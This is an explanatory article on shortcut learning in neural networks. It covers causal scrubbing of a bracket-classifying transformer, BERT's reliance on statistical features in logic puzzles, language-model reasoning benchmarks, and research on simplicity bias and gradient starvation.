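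The 99.99% score limits how bad this weakness can be. Strings that consist of `())(` followed by 36 balanced brackets make up about 4 in 10,000 uniformly random strings of length 40, or about 3 in 10,000 when 26% of the test is balanced. If the random test set contained only strings of length 40, a network that got all of these wrong would exceed the measured error rate of 1 in 10,000. The trained network presumably classifies many of them correctly and fails on a narrower set.

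### What attention patterns leave out

An attention pattern is a table showing how much each position reads from every other position, and it may suggest what rule a network uses. A program can check brackets by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open, and removing the latest one whenever a bracket closes. A network that worked this way might attend from each closing bracket to its partner. Earlier research had reported such stack-like attention in transformers trained on bracket languages.

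In 2023, another group of researchers examined how reliable such readings are. They varied the bracket strings and the network's architecture, and found that networks with nearly perfect accuracy on the same-distribution test and reasonably good accuracy on shifted ones did not typically show stack-like attention. They also showed mathematically that attention spread evenly over the string can be enough to process brackets well. They concluded that a single attention pattern, or a single component of the weights, may not reveal the algorithm, because networks can perform equally well with many different patterns.

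Redwood's averaging head shows how evenly spread attention can work. At any open bracket, how much the head attends to another position does not depend on whether that position holds an open or a closed bracket. Its attention pattern there depends only on the position and the length of the string, so it is the same for balanced and unbalanced strings of the same length. All the information about the brackets is in what the head copies from each position, so the pattern shows that the head averages over the rest of the string but not what it averages.

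### A stand-in inside the explanation

The Redwood researchers tested their explanation of the network by intervening in its workings. Their method, which gives *Causal scrubbing* its title, uses an explanation to predict which parts of the network's activity can be replaced without making its answers worse. If a head passes on only the result of the count test, its output on one string should be interchangeable with its output on any other string with the same count result. The researchers make many such swaps at once, replace all activity that should not matter under the explanation with activity from random strings, and measure how much worse the network's answers become.

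They prefer these swaps to the averages and zeros that other researchers use in ablation, because the component may never produce the average value in normal use. Activity taken from another string keeps all its usual properties except its connection to the current string.

Their score compares two losses:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss after the swaps − original loss) / (loss with shuffled answers).

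The original loss was 0.0003. Shuffling the network's answers among the strings, which destroys any connection with the right ones, raised it to 4.30.

The first explanation they tested, in which the count heads carry the result of the simple count test and the depth head carries the result of the depth test, recovered 88% of the loss. They then plotted the last layer's count head again and saw that it also pushed towards "unbalanced" on strings with equal counts that start with a closed bracket, such as `)(()`. A head that passed on only the count result would treat those strings like balanced ones. Adding the condition on the first bracket raised the recovered loss to 93%. Most of the improvement came on balanced strings, where the loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65, because the count heads no longer received activity from strings that make them push towards "unbalanced".

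The researchers' own explanation used a proxy, the simple count test. The two versions of the test disagree on only 6.3% of uniformly random strings of length 40. In the mix with 26% balanced strings, about 13% of the strings with equal counts start with a closed bracket, so most of the swaps that the mistaken explanation allowed were harmless. The researchers admit that the 88% alone would not have shown them that anything needed correcting, and they expect their other claims to miss details in the same way.

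The 88% figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". A program that gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of 0.573, which is 87% on the same scale. The table includes this constant guess alongside some of the explanations the researchers tested.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
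| Simple count test, depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count test with first bracket open, depth test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The second explanation, with the depth result traced to each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The third, allowing for attention to earlier brackets | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| The fourth, with details of how the count heads get their result | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess, ignoring the string | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

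The most detailed explanation does worse than guessing when measured by loss, but better when measured by accuracy. The results differ because the network stays very confident after the swaps, and the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A constant guess never makes a confident mistake, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanation. Even so, one of the researchers, commenting on *Causal scrubbing* some months later, reported being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores.

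An explanation's score can even rise because the test has become worse. When the researchers made the third explanation more specific, by naming the parts of the network that supply the depth signal, its score rose from 77% to 84%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it should normally lose accuracy. They concluded that the rise was not justified, because mixing activity from several strings had diluted stray signs of imbalance that the explanation failed to account for. They propose letting an opponent search the permitted swaps for those that do the most damage. Another remedy is to examine the loss string by string instead of as one average, which Redwood researchers have also started doing.

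Nobody has fully explained this network, or even some much smaller ones. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, includes one with 432 weights that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. AlgZoo's creators would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's performance from its internal workings as efficiently as by running it on random inputs.

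## Simple logic puzzles: guessing from statistics instead of deducing

The bracket network followed a sound plan imprecisely, but on simple logic puzzles a network can score almost as well without having learned to deduce. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network that solved nearly every puzzle in its usual test, but its accuracy fell sharply when they generated the same kind of puzzle in a different way.

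Each puzzle gives some facts about a person called Alice, a list of if-then rules, and one query. The answer is "yes" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "no" otherwise. A puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and each rule has one to three conditions. The adjectives' ordinary meanings don't matter, so "If tender, then hypocritical" is a valid rule.

Forward chaining solves any such puzzle. It applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it proves the query or finds no new facts. One of the paper's sample puzzles has 66 rules and three facts: Alice is shiny, tender and lonely. The query is whether she is dull.

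| Round | Newly proved | Rule on the way to the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tame, hypocritical, homely | If shiny, then tame |
| 2 | friendly, helpless, proud, perfect | If tame, then friendly |
| 3 | dull, among others | If friendly, then dull |

The answer is "yes", and the puzzle's reasoning depth is 3. Reaching a "no" requires applying the rules until nothing new can be derived. In another sample, the only fact is that Alice is frail, and the query is whether she is disgusted. From the rules, it follows that she is also helpless, broad-minded, impatient and long, but nothing further. One rule would make Alice disgusted if she were frail, long and fancy, but there is no way to prove that she is fancy, so the answer is "no".

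### A network that could solve every puzzle

The network was BERT, a transformer that comes already trained on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every puzzle of this kind that needs at most n − 2 steps, if it has the right weights. In their construction, the first layer stores each rule as three conditions and a conclusion, each with a truth value. In every later layer, attention looks up whether each condition has been proved, and the MLP then computes

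truth of the conclusion = 10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

where s is the sum of the three conditions' truth values and ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Attention gives a true condition a value of at least 0.8 and a false one at most 0.2. Three true conditions make s at least 2.4, and the formula gives exactly 1. A single false condition keeps s at or below 2.2, and the formula gives 0. Rules with fewer conditions get placeholders that are always true.

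The researchers set the weights of a 12-layer BERT this way, and the model solved every puzzle up to depth 10. It therefore has enough capacity for these puzzles, but the proof does not show whether training can find such weights.

### Same puzzles, different frequencies

Choosing puzzles uniformly at random would make over 99.99% of them the largest size, with 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

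- **Rules first:** choose how many adjectives, facts and rules to have, fill them in at random, pick a random query, and compute the answer by forward chaining.
- **Labels first:** mark each adjective true or false at random, then draw facts and rules that are consistent with those marks.

According to the researchers, either method can produce every puzzle, and a puzzle's correct answer doesn't depend on the method. They generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, 80,000 at every depth from 0 to 6, and trained BERT with only the answers as supervision. They also trained it on a mixture of the two sets and tested that model on a third, an altered labels-first version in which queries tended to have more alternative proofs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with averages that weight every depth equally.

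| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 | 88.2 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 66.5 |
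| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 98.8 |
| Both | Altered labels first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 77.8 |

At depth 6, the rules-first model's accuracy falls from 95.5% to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although its average on the unfamiliar puzzles is still 88.2%. The labels-first model drops from 99.9% to 53.0% at depth 2, then does better on deeper puzzles. This pattern is hard to explain as occasional mistakes in otherwise correct deduction, because those would lower accuracy with every extra step. Training on both kinds does not fix the problem, as accuracy still drops to 55.2% at depth 6 on the third set.

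In the stars and moons example, the training distribution never produced an input on which the two rules disagree. Here it can produce every such input, but some are too rare to matter in training. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that explains why. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a share p of the training distribution. For at least one of them, any learning method given fewer than 1/(2p) examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify that rule when it is the correct one. For example, when comparing two binary numbers, "larger than" and "at least as large as" disagree only if the numbers are equal. For random 32-digit binary numbers, this has probability 2⁻³², so the bound is 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion examples.

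### The number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so a puzzle with many rules is more likely to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues call quantities that correlate with the answer in this way statistical features. The number of facts is another. So is the average number of conditions per rule, but a higher average makes "yes" less likely because rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy. The strength of each correlation depends on how the puzzles were generated, so a network that relies on it loses accuracy when the generation method changes.

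Some puzzle sets give away the answer more crudely. In PARARULE Plus, a set of generated logic questions, every question with the answer "false" contained the word "not" and no question with the answer "true" did. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) reports that models easily reached 100% accuracy by using that word, and the researchers had to rewrite the questions. That flaw came from careless design, but the link between rules and provability follows from logic itself, so it will appear in almost any set of puzzles unless someone deliberately removes it.

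Zhang and colleagues removed it by discarding puzzles until "yes" and "no" were equally common at each number of rules. If a share p of the puzzles with a given number of rules have the answer "yes", and p is above one half, balancing them means keeping all the "no" puzzles and an equal number of "yes" puzzles. That leaves a share 2(1 − p) of the original, so keeping the dataset the same size requires generating

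k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many puzzles. At 80 rules, only 339 of 2,322 puzzles survived. The researchers balanced the data up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of the puzzles, by generating ten times as many as they needed. The next table gives the accuracy at depth 6.

| Trained on | Rules first | Balanced rules first | Labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rules first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

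The original model's reliance on the number of rules probably doesn't explain all of the 7.2 points it loses on balanced puzzles, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole loss to it. The model trained on balanced data also loses 2.6 points, so the balanced puzzles seem to be somewhat harder in other ways. The gain on labels-first puzzles, from 57.3% to 68.1%, is better evidence that the feature was hurting generalisation. Most of the gap remains, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to other statistical features. They did not work out the rule that BERT follows, whereas Quirke and Barez largely did so for a model that does addition.

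They argue that nobody can remove all such features together, because combined features predict the answer better than single ones. Among rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "yes", and balancing the answers takes at least 5.5 times as many puzzles. Among those whose average number of conditions also falls in a narrow range, 97.5% have the answer "yes", and balancing takes 20 times as many puzzles. When the number of rules is also fixed at 58, the figures rise to 99.1% and 55.6 times.

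This argument applies to balancing by discarding puzzles. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, edited them instead. To turn a "yes" puzzle into a "no" puzzle, they removed rules or facts until the query was no longer provable, then added others to keep the overall statistics similar. Adding the edited puzzles to the training data cut the correlation between the answer and the number of rules from 0.277 to 0.019, and the correlation between the answer and the number of times the query's adjective appears from 0.431 to 0.078. Editing can evidently weaken several such correlations at once without a huge increase in the resources required, but Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that correlations with more complex features remain.

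### Teaching the steps

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues support a conclusion about one model trained only on puzzles and answers, not their broader claim that the result "naturally extends to other neural models". Later work shows that the gap nearly closes when training includes the reasoning steps between puzzle and answer.

György and colleagues trained a transformer on rules-first puzzles with the forward chaining written out. At each step, the model restates the known facts, copies a rule that applies, and writes down the new fact. It scored 100% on rules-first puzzles, after rounding, and 99.9% on labels-first ones, which György and colleagues stress is still not exact. The same experiment without written steps gave much worse results on both. A model that writes its steps needs to learn only how to apply one rule at a time, and that skill is the same whichever method generated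 the puzzle.

Models can also learn to answer without written steps, but this seems to require a much larger network. Vompa and Tammet trained models to answer directly and, separately, to write out the steps. Even with the edited puzzles, an eight-layer model that answered directly got about 95% of rules-first puzzles right at depth 6 but only 62% of labels-first ones, close to BERT's original gap. With up to 128 layers, direct answers became as accurate as written steps on labels-first puzzles up to depth 6, the greatest depth in training, but written steps still did better on deeper puzzles. Zhang and colleagues' construction needs only eight layers for six steps, so a network can need far more layers to learn a rule than to represent it.

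The choice of training examples also matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies models that write out steps but receive a reward only for the final answer. The models generalised to hard problems when the training data included simple ones, but failed entirely without them.

### Large language models on generated puzzles

Most current language models have learned to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, tested several current models on puzzles in the style of Zhang and colleagues, with depths up to 11. In one version, they replaced the adjectives with meaningless strings such as "y_hu]". GPT-5 got everything right in both versions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words but only about 65% with meaningless strings. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering,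 scored about 65% on both. The researchers counted unreadable responses as "no", so formatting errors may explain part of Claude's drop.

The best models fail when proofs get longer. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models on puzzles written in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. All the models were almost perfect on shallow puzzles, but most got much worse after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate through depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16.

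Accuracy can also decline this way without a shortcut, because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows this accumulation in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose error rate rises with depth but stays below 1%. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answers without extended reasoning, its accuracy collapses as soon as a puzzle needs more than one step. Longer puzzles can also lower accuracy. In *CogniLoad* (2025), the accuracy of the same version of R1 falls from 97% to 27% as the puzzles grow from 20 statements to 250.

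The reasoning steps a model writes out can also follow a pattern from training. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models got the whole solution right every time on familiar combinations of operations, but only 1% of the time on new combinations of the same operations. They tended to copy the most similar reasoning from training, and sometimes wrote correct steps followed by a wrong answer.

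The evidence is least settled for puzzles about cause and effect. CLADDER generates yes-or-no questions from a set of probabilities and a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables affect which. Reasoning models regularly score over 90% on these questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question, certain phrases and the first few probabilities, and it scored 87%. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

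Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, which makes formal causal reasoning impossible. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

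Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% when it answered directly and 94.7% with a medium amount of reasoning. The model's training was the same in both settings, so at least some of the difference probably comes from working through the question.

On CounterBench, a separate set of causal puzzles, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%. The prompts asked for one-word answers, but letting GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reason first did not help. It is odd that models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, and the prompt or the benchmark may be partly responsible. Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing a language model with a simpler one trained on the same public data, so that a high score counts as evidence of reasoning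 only if the simpler model cannot match it using surface features.

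## Two useful features: why training picks the simpler one

BERT had enough layers to solve the logic puzzles by deduction, but training led it to depend on statistics such as the number of rules. This tendency is hard to study in ordinary data because nobody can list every feature that predicts the answer or say how hard each one is to use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they controlled both the features and their difficulty, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

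### Lines and slabs

Each input in these datasets is a list of numbers, and each number is a feature that can predict the label by itself. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. A slab feature divides the number line into regions that alternate between the two classes. Separating the classes takes four cuts when there are five regions (a 5-slab feature) and six when there are seven.

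Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs 1, a 5-slab feature 4 and a 7-slab feature 6. All three can predict the label perfectly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers randomised one feature at a time. They replaced its value in each test example with the value from another example picked at random, and left the label and all the other features unchanged. The feature keeps its usual range of values but is no longer connected to the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network was relying on that feature completely.

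A network may still use a feature even if shuffling it leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose a simple feature and a complex feature each equal +1 or −1, and a network computes 3 × (simple feature) + (complex feature) and predicts the class from the sign of the result. Shuffling the complex feature never changes the prediction, because the simple feature's term is always larger, but the complex feature still affects the score. The researchers therefore also compared the network's raw scores, which in this example would drop in magnitude from 4 to 2 whenever the two features had opposite signs.

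In the first dataset, each input had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once changed neither their answers nor the distribution of their scores. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide fully connected network given 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too difficult to learn.

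A second dataset combined one 5-slab feature with forty-nine 7-slab features. The networks relied entirely on the 5-slab feature, although they had ignored 5-slab features in the first dataset. Whether they use a feature therefore depends on how simple it is compared with the alternatives.

### A digit and a photograph

The researchers found the same preference in images. They joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other always had a one and a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and randomising the photograph did not change their scores. One of the four, GoogLeNet, got 95.4% right when trained on the photographs alone.

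A classifier that uses only the digit is also easy to fool. When the researchers searched for a single small alteration that would change the classifier's answers on many images, 99.3% of the alteration's size was in the digit's pixels.

The preference for the simpler feature can even lower accuracy on the same-distribution test. In another dataset, the linear feature was ambiguous for 10% of the examples. A rule that uses only this feature gets about half of those right, so it can score at most 95%. The other features were 7-slabs that predicted the label perfectly, and networks trained on the slabs alone scored 100%. When both kinds were present, six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, so they had probably memorised many of the ambiguous examples, much as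 Puli's linear model fitted its counterexamples with noise. Varying the learning rate, batch size and other training settings did not change the result.

Two common ways of making networks more robust did not help much either. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several independently trained networks, still used none of the complex features, because all its members had learned the same simple one. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, made the network somewhat harder to fool, but it still did not use the slabs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, had more success with an ensemble whose members were forced to differ. Before training each new network, they removed from the inputs the directions that earlier networks had used. The combined model withstood random noise much better.

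### How the simple feature gets ahead

The first step of training already favours the linear feature. In a linear model, that step changes each weight in proportion to the average of label × feature over the examples, where the label is +1 or −1. If a linear feature is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 for the +1 class and between −1 and −0.1 for the −1 class, this average is 0.55. If a slab feature is laid out symmetrically around zero, its average is zero in both classes, so its weight does not change. A network with a hidden layer that starts from small random weights behaves roughly the same way at first. Shah and colleagues proved for one such network that the weights on a 3-slab feature barely move while those on a linear feature grow.

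This fits a more general pattern. *Position* (2026) reviews earlier results and reports that networks first learn differences between the classes' averages, then differences in how features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics.

A head start would not matter if the network caught up later. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain why it may not. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is

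loss = log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the example's margin, positive if the answer is right and larger if the network is more confident. The strength with which an example pushes on the weights is the slope of this loss, 1/(1 + e^m). At m = 0 the push is 0.5. Once the simple feature has raised m to 5, it is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The examples that could have taught the network the complex feature now contribute almost nothing, because the network already gets them right.

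In their simplest demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, switching to another optimisation method and adding standard regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

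Their formal definition says that feature i starves feature j if strengthening i reduces the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact in a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its weights. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones.

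If confidence cuts off the learning signal, limiting confidence should restore it. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs and tested it on coloured digits. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in about 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network's test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training, 68.4% with the penalty, and 73.0% when it was trained without colour.

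Both networks scored 9.4% on images that showed only the colour, which means that both still followed it. When the digit was visible, its shape usually outweighed the colour in the penalised network. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using results on the shifted test, which a developer could not normally do. Colour was also the better predictor in training, so the standard network's reliance on it is not by itself evidence of simplicity bias.

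### An easy task that still goes wrong

A network can also learn a shortcut that is no simpler than the intended rule. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which a linear boundary on the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious cue is right only some of the time, so relying on the cue seems pointless.

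Their smallest example has a core feature equal to the label, +1 or −1, and a cue that is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability p. Write a for the weight on the core feature and b for the weight on the cue. As with Puli's linear model, long training leads to the smallest weights that give every training example a fixed margin, here 1. This requires

a + b ≥ 1 where the cue agrees, and a − b ≥ 1 where it does not.

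Adding the two conditions gives a ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is a = 1 and b = 0. The model's output therefore doesn't depend on the cue, however often the cue agrees with the label.

Two things can upset this result. Nagarajan and colleagues call one a geometric skew. In real data, some examples are harder than others, and a small group may happen to contain no hard ones. Suppose the core feature is ±4 for easy examples and ±1 for hard ones, the cue is ±2, and all the examples whose cue disagrees with the label are easy. Using the core feature alone still requires a weight of 1 to give the hard examples a margin of 1. But weights of 0.4 on the core feature and 0.3 on the cue also give every training example a margin of at least 1. The sum of the squared weights is then 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 instead of 1. No smaller sum gives this margin, so training approaches this solution. The table shows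 its scores for examples of the positive class.

| Example | Core feature | Cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, cue agrees | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Hard, cue agrees | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Easy, cue disagrees | 4 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Hard, cue disagrees (absent from training) | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The model gets the last example wrong, although the core feature determines the label and the model gives that feature the larger weight.

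Nagarajan and colleagues found the conditions for this skew in real images. A linear classifier trained on features computed from MNIST digits needed larger weights to fit more examples, and CIFAR-10 gave similar results. They did not establish why, but they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. They also proved bounds on the cue's weight. If r is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority group with core features alone, divided by the size needed to fit the whole dataset, then a cue of ±1 gets a weight of at least 1 − 2√r. For r = 0.01, that is 0.8. Another bound shows that the weight shrinks to zero as r approaches 1.

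The other problem, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. The first step of training moves the weights towards the average of label × feature, which is 1 for the core feature and 2p − 1 for the cue. With p = 0.9, the cue's weight starts out at 0.8 times the core feature's. Later steps ought to correct this, but they become smaller and smaller as the loss falls. Solving the equations for the four-point example, with a loss of e^(−m) and continuous training for a time t, gives approximately

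b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and a = ln(2t√(p(1 − p))).

For p = 0.9, b settles at about 1.10 and a grows as ln(0.6t). The ratio b/a is 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. The model classifies all four points correctly throughout, but at t = 1,000 a misleading cue about six times as strong as in training would change its answer.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of the same set of images, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They duplicated the images in the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large. Duplication adds no new points, so it leaves the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

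### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that people tend to confuse when they call a feature "simple" or "strong". A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input, which depends on factors such as the feature's size and whether a complicated transformation hides it.

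The researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but took up more of the input's range. Since neither feature was perfect and the two were correlated, the best possible classifier could use both. The researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than this ideal classifier did. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the ideal classifier did, and deeper networks showed a larger bias. Linear models showed relatively little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce the bias.

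For very wide networks with one hidden layer, and with several mathematical approximations, they derived a simple comparison. The network depends more on the feature with the larger product

a × μ,

where a is the feature's size and μ is how far its class averages lie from zero, in units of its random spread. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04. According to this formula, the less predictive feature wins once it is about 24% larger. The approximations make the exact threshold doubtful, but the formula shows how size can make up for a lower success rate.

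In pictures, the natural counterpart of size is the number of pixels an object covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, favoured the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if the square's colour was more reliable. This may help explain why classifiers often rely on the background of a photograph.

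The finding that linear models are nearly unbiased seems to conflict with Puli's and Nagarajan's results, in which linear models did learn shortcuts. The data probably explains the difference. Puli's linear model memorised noise to fit the examples where the shortcut fails, but a linear model can't do this with Hermann's inputs because they vary in only two directions.

### A few examples can be enough

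A network can learn a spurious cue that appears in only a few training examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise spread over the image, one to three training examples were enough to clearly increase that count. Small, concentrated patterns were harder to learn.

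This hardly showed in accuracy on unmodified MNIST test images, where all the trained networks scored between 97.6% and 98.3%, whether the training data contained no altered images or thousands. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered training examples.

The researchers also tested a natural cue, the setting of a photograph. They removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind. In their experiments with added patterns, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random noise in the inputs each reduced the effect, but neither eliminated it.

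In Yang's data, every training image with the pattern belongs to the same class, so a network can associate the pattern with that class without making any training error. The results therefore may not contradict the idea that frequent features crowd out rare ones. The paper's linear analysis suggests that a network learns this association most easily when the pattern is strong compared with the ordinary variation in the same pixels.

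### Where the bias helps

A large network can fit even randomly labelled data perfectly, so without some preference among rules it would have little chance of generalising. Before the work by Shah and colleagues, most researchers discussed simplicity bias as a reason networks do not overfit. Pezeshki and colleagues accept that gradient starvation can also prevent overfitting. If the strongest features predict the label in both training and test data, a network that learns only those features avoids fitting weaker patterns that occur only by chance.

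The constructed datasets probably exaggerate the harm. In the joined images, the digit is always present, clear and correct, so a network can remove almost all the loss by using the digit alone. Cues in ordinary photographs are often missing or misleading, so the network can reduce its errors further by using other features. Morwani and colleagues criticise the earlier evidence for resting on such "semi-real" datasets, although they argue that the bias itself is general. They proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, for a broad class of data with one linearly separable feature. They also found that the answers of networks trained on real photographs depended on a few directions in the input, even though the remaining directions contained enough information to train another accurate classifier.

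Researchers also disagree about what "simple" means. Shah and colleagues count the pieces of a decision boundary, while others measure how rapidly a function varies or how many linear regions a network uses. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that these definitions are not equivalent. In the regression theory of *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a spurious feature is simpler if it varies more along its main direction, which is closer to Hermann's availability. *Position* raises the possibility that networks are biased toward frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that the frequent patterns happen to be simple in the data people collect.

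### When networks learn the complex feature

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels as briefly as possible. The length of the description is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. A more complex rule is worth learning only if it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the rule.

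Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time. Correcting its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example (the entropy of a 10% error rate). If a perfect rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives the shorter total description after about 21,000 examples. If the shortcut is also perfect on the training data, as in the joined images, it needs no corrections, so the complex rule gives a longer total description however much of that data is added. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the order their theory predicts. More data is not always better in their account, because it can also make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

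*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a true signal that depends on a combination of two inputs, and a simpler spurious feature. The paper proves that the spurious feature competes with the signal and eventually suppresses it. Consistent with the earlier result for the extreme case, the spurious feature always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

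When the training data do contain exceptions, further training may correct the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that, in experiments with coloured digits, networks learned colour quickly and relied mainly on the digit only later, though noise in the data could keep the shortcut in place. The size of the training steps also matters. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes large updates that "reset" a network's growing use of colour, presumably when it misclassified digits in the unusual colour.

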